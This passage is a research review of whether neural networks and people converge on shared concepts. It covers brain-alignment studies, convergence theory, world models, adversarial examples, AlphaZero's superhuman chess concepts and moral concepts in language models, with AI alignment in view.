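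Within each family, more capable models were more similar to models from other families, both locally (measured by shared neighbours) and globally (measured by CKA). Model size didn't consistently predict either kind of similarity.

More capable EEG models were more similar to language models globally, but not consistently more similar locally, and the results for vision models were mixed. Waehner and colleagues would have expected nearly the reverse from earlier work on vision and language models, where local agreement survived correction and the global trend largely disappeared. They suggest, but didn't test, that low-level sensory signals determine which moments of EEG look most alike, while the overall arrangement weakly reflects meaning.

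The study used six viewers and one television series, so it can't settle whether the brain's representations converge with those of language models. Its results are still a reason not to assume that the local pattern found in vision and language holds everywhere.

### What noisy recordings can establish

Networks with very different designs often match brain recordings about equally well. This is probably partly because they have learned the same things, as Chen and Bonner argue, and partly because the recordings are too coarse to tell them apart. Raugel and colleagues note that fMRI and MEG measure whole populations of neurons and may miss fine-grained mechanisms. Two networks that separate animals from tools in the same way could therefore receive similar scores even if they represent individual animals differently.

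The ranking of networks also depends on the measure. *Only Brains Align with Brains*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, proposes a stricter test. Each region of one person's brain resembles some regions of another person's brain more than others, and a good model should reproduce that pattern. Other brains passed this test, but the models did not.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied a similar requirement to language models, along with several other tests and controls. None of 146 combinations of model and recording passed, although 196 of 414 comparisons had appeared to beat a simple baseline before the strictest controls.

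Jia also checked whether brain recordings would pass the same test. In one dataset, patterns from different recording sessions matched on all nine measures. In a second dataset, patterns from different people matched on none. A language model's failure on the second dataset is therefore little evidence of whether it thinks like a person, because people fail too. The first dataset is more informative, but its check used only three pairs of sessions.

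Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, compared 14 image networks with fMRI recordings. The networks fully captured how early visual areas represent real objects, but not how higher areas do. For artificial objects, they did not fully capture the representations in either, although people process real and artificial objects with the same neural circuits. These networks are now old, but the result suggests that a match on familiar things may not extend to unfamiliar ones.

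### Choosing the odd one out

Human judgements avoid scanner noise and come closer than brain scans to the concepts people use. In the usual task, a person sees three pictures, such as a cat, a dog and a lorry, and picks the one least like the other two. From millions of such choices, researchers can work out a small set of dimensions that would explain them, such as how animal-like or metallic something is.

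Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used the same method to derive dimensions for people and for an image classifier. Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar, but people relied mostly on what things are, while the network relied much more on how they look. Closer tests showed that the network's dimensions only approximated the human ones. As a hypothetical example, a dimension that seems to stand for "animal" might also respond strongly to a fur coat.

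The later study of 162 vision models by Mahner, Roth and colleagues suggests this difference is smaller in the dimensions that networks share. They used 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object to reduce each model to 50 dimensions. Online raters looked at the photographs that scored highest on a dimension. The raters could find no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4% of the most shared ones. In 80% of the most shared ones, they saw that the photographs had a kind of object or idea in common, sometimes with a similar appearance.

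Models with more universal dimensions also predicted activity better in a part of the monkey brain that helps recognise objects, with a correlation of 0.74 across models. Mahner, Roth and colleagues then predicted people's odd-one-out choices using only half of each model's dimensions. The more universal half gave an average accuracy of 42%, a reliable but modest improvement on the other half's 37%. Guessing would give 33%.

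Two other results from the same study fit the optimistic view less well. Removing a model-specific dimension disturbed a model's arrangement of the photographs about as much as removing a universal one, so the parts that people can't interpret aren't negligible. Universality also had almost no correlation with a model's accuracy (−0.04) or size (0.08), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable vision models always become more alike.

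Even a large set of judgements may not identify which network is most human-like. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices, using a regression to reweight each model's features. They then generated artificial choices from each fitted model and checked which of the 20 predicted those choices best. It wasn't always the model that had generated them. If the method can misidentify a known source, a good fit to human choices doesn't prove that a network represents objects as people do.

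Training can also reduce the gap directly. People sort things at several levels, so a spaniel is also a dog and an animal. Muttenthaler and colleagues argued in 2025 that vision models don't capture all of these levels, and trained models further to reproduce human similarity judgements. Mahner, Roth and colleagues examined nine of the resulting models. The dimensions became more universal in eight of them, and predictions of both monkey brain activity and human choices also improved.

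So some of the mismatch between networks and people is correctable, which is encouraging for giving an AI human concepts. But ordinary training had left out part of the human arrangement, even though most of these models had learned from pictures that people took or selected. The correction also needed human judgements, which people can supply easily for spaniels and lorries, but not for a situation they don't understand, like the skilled tampering in the SmartVault.

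## Why networks converge: the world, the data or the design

Today's agreement between networks should survive changes in how engineers build and train AI systems if it comes from the structure of the world, but it may not if it comes from shared human data or a shared design.

We can't tell these causes apart using similarity scores alone. Suppose a hundred students hand in nearly identical maps of an island. They may have surveyed it accurately, copied the same atlas or used the same faulty compass. To find out which, we would have to take away the atlas or replace the compass and see whether the maps still matched.

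### Three pressures towards a common solution

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons for networks to converge. One is that few representations work for many tasks at once. A network that only has to tell day from night can represent a photograph by its average brightness, or in many other ways. If it also has to name animals and judge distances, most of those representations no longer work.

Another reason is capacity. If one representation is best for a given kind of training, two small networks may be unable to reach it and end up with different representations. Larger networks are more likely to get close to the best one, and therefore to each other. Finally, training tends to favour simple solutions, even though a large network could fit its data in many more complicated ways. Huh and colleagues expect this preference to get stronger as networks grow.

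These three pressures are sensible reasons to expect convergence, but they don't establish that networks converge on the way the world is, because they would also act on networks that learned only from fairy tales. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and that some designs succeed partly because they suit the available computer chips. Both factors could make networks more alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to general systems, since a program that predicts protein shapes may share little with one that keeps a car in its lane.

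### What networks would learn in an idealised world

Huh and colleagues also describe an imaginary world in which networks would converge on the statistics of events themselves. The world is a sequence of separate events, and a "contrastive" learner receives pairs of observations of them. Some pairs come from nearby moments and others are random, and the learner has to tell which is which. Its best strategy is to give observations a and b vectors whose inner product is

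⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + c

P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b, P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each observation, and c is a constant. The logarithm, known as pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Suppose snow and sledges each have a probability of 0.01 and form a nearby pair with a probability of 0.005. By chance, they would form a pair with a probability of 0.0001, so they occur together 50 times as often as expected, and the logarithm is about 3.9. If snow and camels occur together only a tenth as often as they would by chance, their logarithm is about −2.3.

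Suppose one learner sees photographs of events and another reads words for them. If each event always produces the same photograph and the same word, and no two events share a photograph or a word, then any two photographs occur together exactly as often as the two matching words. Both learners therefore learn the same table of inner products, apart from the constant, although neither has seen the other's data.

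Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they appear near each other in photographs, and compared the result with the way language models arrange colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

The proof strictly holds only if observations lose no information and involve no randomness. A diamond and a good glass copy can produce the same photograph, so a network trained only on photographs can't tell them apart, however many it sees. Huh and colleagues suggest that in such cases similarity between networks would rise only to a limit set by the networks' capacity and the information their data shares.

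The probabilities also describe the data, which may be an unrepresentative sample of the world. People seldom write that a banana is yellow, but they may well mention that one is green. A network trained on text could then associate bananas with green more strongly than a network trained on photographs. Two networks trained on the same text would share this distortion, so their agreement would reflect how people write about bananas rather than what color bananas usually are.

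### Why untrained networks can look alike

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared how 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters represent 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They also tested untrained versions with random weights. The untrained models had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that the models start out alike because they share a design, and that training makes them less alike. They attribute the similarity that remains after training to the shared design and to patterns in the shared data, so they don't consider it evidence of a common model of reality.

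Chance could account for much of the 0.864. CKA is inflated when vectors are long compared with the number of items, and models of this size typically use vectors of about 1,500 to 5,000 numbers. With 800 items, unrelated random vectors of those lengths would have a CKA of roughly 0.65 to 0.86. Trained networks can score below that range if their activity is concentrated in a few directions, which lowers the chance level. CKA alone is therefore not enough to establish that learning drove the models apart.

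The neighbour scores are harder to dismiss. Usama and Chang also measured what percentage of each problem's five nearest neighbours two models had in common. Untrained models shared 59.2% and trained models shared 43.5%, compared with less than 1% expected by chance.

Besides their shared design, the input could also explain why untrained networks look alike, because an untrained network passes on much of the similarity already in its input. Two problems about the price of apples share many words, so a network that simply mixes the words together will tend to place the problems close together. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same effect in image networks. Two random networks looked alike under CKA, but once the calculation allowed for the similarity of the inputs, they were much less alike than a pair of trained networks.

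Training may therefore replace one kind of similarity with another, much as Chen and Bonner's untrained vision networks shared patterns of light and their trained ones shared broad categories. Overall similarity can fall even as networks come to share more useful features. Usama and Chang's results are a good reason to compare trained networks with untrained ones before attributing any similarity to learning, but they don't show that the similarity among trained networks is left over from their design.

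They also found that models were more alike on problems most of them failed than on problems most of them solved. This remained true when they added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but mathematics was an exception.

| Comparison | CKA on hard problems | CKA on easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| 14 models, all subjects | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| With the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models | 0.901 | 0.839 |
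| Four models without instruction training | 0.962 | 0.827 |
| 14 models, mathematics only | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems, models spread their attention over the whole text instead of picking out the words that matter, which makes their representations more alike. In mathematics, few methods give the right answer, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways.

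Sample size can't explain the overall gap, because the hard group (201 problems) and the easy group (224) are almost the same size. It might explain some of the differences between subjects, each of which had only 200 problems. If few science problems were hard and few mathematics problems were easy, the small samples would inflate CKA for hard science and easy mathematics, which is the pattern Usama and Chang found.

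Even a real gap wouldn't contradict the Platonic representation hypothesis as directly as they suggest. Huh and colleagues predict that more capable models will be more alike, not that models will be most alike on the problems they solve. A model can represent a question well and still answer it incorrectly. The finding does support Usama and Chang's warning that models may agree because they share failures.

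Similarity also varied by layer, averaging 0.875 in the layers before a model's activity begins to reveal whether it will answer correctly and 0.274 in the later ones. Usama and Chang infer that models read a problem in similar ways but work out their answers differently. That may be right, but *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA depends almost entirely on the directions in which activity varies most. If a few of those directions are peculiar to each model, they could produce part of the drop.

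### Changing the data or the design

Researchers can learn more about why networks converge by changing one possible cause and keeping the others fixed. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) surveys many cases in which similarity persists, such as word vectors of different languages that a simple rotation can match up. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) adds that networks trained on photographs of objects learn representations similar to those of networks trained on photographs of places. But people wrote all the texts and took all the photographs, so these results only show that networks don't need the *same* human data to agree.

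More drastic changes to the training data do affect how much models agree with people, as Raugel and colleagues found when they trained vision models on satellite and microscope images.

Design matters too. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that similarity between language models depended more on their design family than on who trained them or where their data came from. In tests of four models, three grouped concepts that often come up together, but only one reliably grouped synonyms with very different wording. We would expect this if models mainly share patterns of which words appear together. The paper leaves the question open, partly because models with different designs also tend to have different data.

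The most relevant experiment concerns world models, which are networks that predict the results of actions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained predictors in five simulated environments, with tasks such as moving through a maze, pushing an object and handling a rope. Each predictor saw its environment through a ready-made vision network that stayed fixed. The vision networks differed, but the predictors all had the same six-layer design. Training minimised

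‖ψ(z, a) − z′‖²

where z is the vision network's description of the recent pictures, a is the actions, ψ is the predictor and z′ is the description of the next picture.

Li and colleagues chose as their reference the predictor that planned best overall, which used a small DINOv2 network. Predictors that used two different vision networks, SigLIP and MAE, shared more nearest neighbours with the reference as training went on. The vision networks were already somewhat alike, but early in training the predictors were usually less alike than the vision networks. The predictors then became more alike, generally without moving closer to their own vision networks. Their similarity therefore wasn't simply carried over from the vision networks, and learning to predict the same environment seems to have brought them together.

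A predictor that used ResNet, a vision network with an older design, remained very different from the others. Poor performance doesn't seem to fully explain this. The predictor succeeded in only 26% of pushing trials, compared with 90% for the reference, but in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the DINOv2 predictors, and was still the least similar. This fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis, under which agreement depends on similar learners as well as similar environments.

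Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, using small trained adapters. With the DINOv2 predictor in front and the SigLIP predictor behind, the combination solved the maze in 90% of trials and a task with a wall in 62%. On its own, each predictor had solved the maze every time and the wall task in 86–90% of trials. With the MAE predictor in front and the DINOv2 predictor behind, the combination solved the maze in 74% of trials and the wall task in only 2%, so similar predictors weren't always interchangeable.

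These results are some evidence that an environment can make networks converge, because the predictors had to learn how each environment responds to actions. But the predictors shared a design, as did most of the vision networks, and all the vision networks had learned from human photographs. The similarity also didn't keep rising steadily with longer training.

### When equal predictions require equal representations

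Theorists have asked whether two networks that predict equally well must also represent the world alike. A language model turns the text so far, x, into a final vector f(x), and has a vector g(y) for each possible next token y. It predicts y with probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Suppose a second model, with vectors f₂ and g₂ of the same length, gives exactly the same probabilities. Choose any token y₀ for comparison. The ratio of p(y | x) to p(y₀ | x) must be the same in both models, and taking logarithms gives

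f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f₂(x)·(g₂(y) − g₂(y₀))

If the vectors have m entries, we can write this equation for m different tokens and solve for f(x). The solution is f(x) = A f₂(x), with the same matrix A for every text. So if we can read a concept from one model's final vectors with a weighted sum, we can also read it from the other's. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives the full proof, which requires the token vectors to point in enough different directions to make the equations solvable. The theorem holds for any design of the earlier layers, but it doesn't cover their representations.

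Real models make similar but not identical predictions, and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantee can then fail. Training usually minimises a measure of error closely related to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives little weight to rare outcomes. If one model gives an outcome a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the disagreement adds only about seven millionths to the divergence, even though the vectors that produce those probabilities can be very different.

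Nielsen and colleagues tested this by training student networks to copy a teacher network's probabilities. The teacher classified birds by species, and its vectors also encoded details such as crest colour. Students that minimised the KL divergence classified species at least as well as the teacher, but a linear test recovered the details from their vectors barely more accurately than chance. Other students matched the logarithms of the teacher's probabilities, which gave rare outcomes more weight. The same test recovered far more of the details from these students, with an accuracy 17 percentage points below the teacher's in one version.

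So a network can give the same answers as another and still lose concepts that people recognise. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents has a similar weakness. This matters for the SmartVault because skilled tampering is rare, and two models could treat it very differently with little effect on their training scores.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites theorems that predict convergence under several other training methods, but only for networks that reach the best possible solution on suitable kinds of data.

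*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) treats world models as transducers, which have hidden states, receive actions and give the probability of each observation. Two ordinary transducers can behave identically without sharing a simplest form, even approximately. In a predictive transducer, however, the current state, action and observation together determine the next state. Cifuentes proves that, under some further conditions, two predictive transducers that behave nearly alike have nearly the same simplest form. A similar result holds for linear transducers, whose states are vectors. Whether these theorems apply to AI systems depends on which kind of world model networks learn, and so far experimenters have found partial signs of the predictive kind.

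### Networks with the same output and different internals

Training can also produce a disorderly network when an orderly one with the same output exists. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, starting from random weights in the same layout of neurons.

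They then displayed the output of every neuron as a picture. In the bred network, the left and right sides of the pictures match from an early layer onwards, and different neurons handle parts such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network has hardly any symmetry until its final layer. Changing a single connection in the bred network could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas doing so in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

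Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network is orderly along directions that combine several neurons. It still looked disorderly when they examined the main directions in which its activity varies and when they changed many weights at once in random directions.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for counting different things. GPT-3 is an old model, and they accept that such errors may disappear as models grow, but they argue that the disorder could remain inside them.

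The skull example shows that a preference for simple solutions doesn't always produce a tidy network. But the trained network learned only one picture, and such a narrow task leaves many possible solutions, so Huh and colleagues wouldn't expect convergence here. People also guided the breeding of the other network and may have favoured pictures that varied in ways they found meaningful. We therefore can't infer from this experiment how disorderly a network will be after learning thousands of tasks. If large networks do split a concept into unconnected pieces, a researcher who finds one piece of "diamond" could miss the others.

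### Whether networks converge on reality

Some philosophers accept that networks converge but deny that they converge on reality. *Reality and Practice* points out that Huh and colleagues' mathematics compares only relations between items, and that the end point is a table of how often things occur together in the data. The mathematics does not require an ideal reality, of the kind Plato imagined, behind that table. The paper draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy and treats categories as useful groupings that people develop through shared activities. If so, networks are converging on the way people currently use words and pictures, and the end point may move as people change.

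*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* gives a causal version of this account. People experience certain things together, so they write about them and photograph them together, and networks learn the pattern. This explains why text and image models can both place dragons near serpents and monsters, even though dragons don't exist. Photographs also reflect how people see. Ordinary cameras record only visible light, usually from about eye level, and image compression discards details that people wouldn't notice.

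None of this rules out the world as a cause. People experience mountains and trails together because mountains have trails on them. The paper mainly disputes whether networks find the fundamental structure of reality, but that question matters little for safety. Chairs aren't fundamental, and it would still be useful if an AI had our concept of a chair. The more serious worry is that human senses and interests determine which patterns reach the networks, so a system with different sensors and interests might learn different patterns.

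Even if the world caused the agreement, we would still have to work out what the shared representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests an answer from teleosemantics, a family of theories that ties the content of a representation to its function. On such a theory, an internal state stands for diamonds, and not also for glass copies, if its function is to guide actions that succeed only with real diamonds. Classical versions derive functions from evolution, which would exclude AI systems. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that functions can also come from learning and feedback. To apply his view to a network, researchers would have to establish what counts as success for it.

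### An experiment that would separate the causes

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* proposes simulated worlds with known underlying variables. A program would generate pictures, sounds and text from the same world, and researchers would check whether separately trained networks recover those variables. The paper also suggests comparing data from different cultures and species.

Training capable models on no human-made data would help most in predicting how future AI systems will think. These models would explore a simulated world through their own sensors and experiments. Researchers would compare them with a standard model trained on human players' pictures and descriptions of the same world, and would vary the models' design separately from their data.

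| Change from the standard model | If the world causes agreement | If human data does | If the design does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human-made data | Agreement remains | Agreement falls | Agreement remains |
| Different design | Agreement remains | Agreement remains | Agreement falls |
| Both | Agreement remains | Agreement falls | Agreement falls |

A mixture of causes would give results in between. The models would need to master many tasks, since narrow systems might differ only because their tasks allow many solutions. The programmers would also have to simulate the physics at a low level. If they wrote "door" and "key" into the program, models could recover those concepts from the code's behaviour, and the experiment would again be testing human categories. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it meets the condition on data, but people invented the rules of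 chess, and a chessboard is much simpler than our world.

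## Does agreement cover values and survive optimisation?

Convergence is reassuring only if AIs share the concepts that matter for safety, and keep sharing them when a system optimises hard. Most of the experiments so far compared networks on ordinary photographs and sentences, so they tested neither requirement. Other researchers have searched for pictures on which networks and people disagree, studied a chess system that plays better than any human, and looked for moral concepts inside language models.

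### Pictures made to fool a network

Image classifiers agree with people about most natural photographs. But someone who can adjust the pixels can make a classifier confidently wrong with a change people barely see. For example, a classifier may label a photograph of an apple as a toaster after faint noise is added, even though people still see an apple. Researchers have known about such pictures, called adversarial examples, since 2013.

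A simplified classifier shows how this can happen. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. Suppose the classifier calculates a "toaster" score by adding half of these numbers and subtracting the rest. If we randomly raise or lower each number by 8, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 8 × √3,072 ≈ 440. An attacker can instead raise every number that the classifier adds and lower every number that it subtracts. The score then rises by 8 × 3,072 = 24,576, although each number has still changed by only 8. Real classifiers are more complicated, but an attacker can still calculate which way to change each number, so a classifier that copes well with random noise can still fail when somebody chooses the noise.

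Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggest that the rule a network learns differs slightly from the one people use. The two rules agree in most cases, and ordinary tests cover only those, while an attacker looks for cases where the rules disagree.

A picture made to fool one network also tends to fool other networks, even ones with different designs, but it fools people far less. So networks share some cues that people don't use, as pessimists about shared concepts would expect. But people may not be completely immune, since Fort and Lakshminarayanan cite an experiment in which adversarial pictures misled some people who saw them very briefly.

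### Several resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that some of the mismatch comes from how networks receive pictures. Our eyes constantly make small movements, so we see many slightly different views of an object, some sharper than others, whereas a standard classifier receives one fixed grid of pixels. They therefore gave their classifier four copies of each picture to classify together. The copies were 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, with random noise and small shifts in position, contrast and colour.

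Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used the network's earlier layers. When an attack makes the last layer classify an image of a dog as a car, the activity in most earlier layers still looks like the activity for a dog. They trained a simple classifier on each layer and combined the results using a rule that stops any single layer from dominating.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the method on two collections of small pictures, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8. They didn't use adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked pictures with the correct labels. Under attack, their best classifiers still got about 72% of CIFAR-10 and 48% of CIFAR-100 right. The best earlier results, from classifiers which used adversarial training, were about 74% and 43%.

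The attacks also looked meaningful when they were allowed to change the picture much more, by up to 128 per pixel value. They turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow, and an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and spiky. Starting from a plain grey square, they drew recognisable objects. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model is usually hard to attack if the attacks on it make sense to people.

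*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses this work as its main case study. It interprets the work as showing that a network trained on internet pictures can acquire human-like concepts of mountains and elephants, but only if its design makes it consistent across scales. This is encouraging about what networks can learn, but it also means that two networks could agree with people equally well on ordinary photographs while only one had a concept close to ours.

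Later in 2024, stronger attacks undermined much of the evidence for this reading. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the classifier's randomness and its rule for combining layers had made the standard attacks less effective at exposing its weaknesses. They attacked a version that averaged the layers, using many runs to average out the randomness, and then tested the original classifier on the resulting images.

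| Attack | CIFAR-10 correct | CIFAR-100 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Attacks adapted to this classifier | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Some of the small changes the researchers found made sense to people, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others didn't. They concluded that a network's attacks looking meaningful to people isn't a reliable sign that the network is robust.

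The large changes are still evidence that the network learned something like our idea of a dinosaur. But it also relied on cues we don't use, and an attack limited to small changes could exploit them. The multi-resolution design therefore seems to have reduced the mismatch between the network's concepts and ours without removing it.

Adversarial training has held up better, but like training on human similarity judgements, it works only where people can supply the right answers.

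### Chess concepts that people didn't have

AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, lets us test whether a system keeps human concepts once it surpasses people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that simple regressions could read many human chess concepts from the network's activity. AlphaZero's training used no human data and didn't reward human-like play, so the rules of chess were enough to produce these concepts. AlphaZero still had them after it had become much stronger than any person, which is some evidence against the view that powerful AIs outgrow human concepts.

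Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. AlphaZero combines a network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search that looks ahead. Schut and colleagues chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. They then compared the continuation that the search preferred with worse ones, and looked for a direction v in the network's activity that separates them:

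minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

z⁺ₜ is the network's activity after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its activity after t moves of a worse one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries, and keeping it small makes v depend on as few units as possible. The direction then stands for something that the preferred plan has more of, such as active pieces. Reversing the inequality finds things that the plan avoids.

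This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared each remaining concept with the network's activity on human games and on AlphaZero's own games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better. That removed 27.1% of those left, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

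Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts. Each tried about four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried about four new puzzles on the same concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
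| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and still stand better. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" and went from solving none of the four puzzles on that concept to two of four new ones.

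The experiment was small, and it had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. The grandmasters might have learned to look for surprising moves in general rather than particular concepts. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility, but they think it is less likely with players who look for such moves all the time. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also describes an apparent failure with a concept about valuing space more than material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position before studying the concept, but rejected its move in another position afterwards.

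### Why chess is an easy case

The results suggest that people can learn some superhuman concepts, but chess makes them unusually easy to translate. AlphaZero and a grandmaster share the same board, rules and goal. Many of the new concepts combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual principles, such as giving up the queen for a long-term advantage. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues imagine, an AI's model might contain nothing as familiar as a diamond or a robber.

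Chess players can also check a new idea by having a chess program play out the replies to a move they doubt. As Schut and colleagues point out, confirming the value of a new concept is harder in science or medicine. People have also studied chess for centuries, and these students were among the best players in the world.

The selection of concepts helped too. Schut and colleagues only considered concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's activity, and kept those that a weaker network could learn from examples. Many of the 97.6% of candidates they removed were familiar or too narrow to be useful, so that figure isn't an estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people. But we can't tell from the experiment how many concepts people would be unable to learn.

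Even where the teaching worked, the grandmasters learned to find more of the right moves, which doesn't mean they could explain the concept. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them. Someone approving an AI's plan for a power station would probably want more than a feel for which plans the AI prefers.

### Moral concepts in language models

Many studies of moral concepts in AI use moral foundations theory, which divides human moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and sometimes liberty.

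Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five of these foundations in 14 language models from four families. They used short descriptions of moral violations to find the direction in a model's activity that separated each foundation from the rest. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

Seven of the models had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. All five directions worked in all seven, so the models had picked up these distinctions from human writing. But some of the separations were weak. The study shows only that a post about a given foundation scored higher than a comparison post more than 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Yu and colleagues also reported the best layer for each model and foundation, which tends to make results look stronger than they are.

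Later training made care much easier to separate in one Llama model but made all five moral foundations harder to separate in one Qwen model.

Models may also organise these concepts differently from people. According to the theory, care, fairness and liberty belong together because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity belong together because they hold groups together. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found no sign of this division in three models from one laboratory. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory separates. But six foundations can be split into two sets of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the theory would have occurred by chance one time in ten. The six directions did share something that was absent from the matched non-moral concepts, which could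 be a general idea of morality or just a response to emotional content.

Models also represent valence, meaning how good or bad something feels. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) tested 14 language models. In seven of them, a single direction had a correlation above 0.85 with a behavioural measure of valence. Six of those seven were different sizes of Qwen3. The correlation was weaker in newer Llama and Gemma models, and undetectable in three small older models.

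*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found valence in two more models, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.76. One represented it in its early layers, while the other built it up gradually through to its late layers. Two models can therefore form similar concepts in different ways, and a tool that reads a concept from one layer of a model might detect little in the same layer of another.

### When one kind of good affects another

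In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep moral goodness separate from other kinds. They wrote 17 sentences about good and bad deeds, such as donating a kidney to a stranger or selling fake cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical mistakes. People and models rated how moral the deeds were and how grammatical the sentences were.

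The moral ratings of three models closely matched people's, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98. But the morality of the deed a sentence described also affected some models' judgments of its grammar. Asked to rate grammar from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. Its moral and grammar ratings correlated at 0.46, compared with 0.05 for people's.

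Cho and colleagues also added an irrelevant object to each sentence. In one, the narrator is donating a kidney and notices a nurse wearing a cheap or expensive watch. The models then had to rate economic value.

| Model | Correlation of economic ratings with moral ratings | Correlation of economic ratings with the object's price |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.37 | 0.26 |
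| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The economic result is less convincing than the grammar result because the models rated whole sentences, and Cho and colleagues compared those ratings with shop prices rather than with people's ratings. A person might also think a sentence about donating a kidney describes something more valuable than a watch.

The confusion about grammar occurred mostly in open models and varied by model family. Larger models weren't less prone to it. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction inside the models, the models stopped mixing moral value with other kinds of value, so the direction was at least partly responsible.

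Qwen2.5 7B uses its moral direction even where people would ignore morality. If we had compared only the moral ratings, we would have missed this and concluded that the model shares our concept of moral goodness. An AI that did the same might favour a report that describes good deeds when looking for the best-written one.

### How this bears on Yudkowsky's prediction

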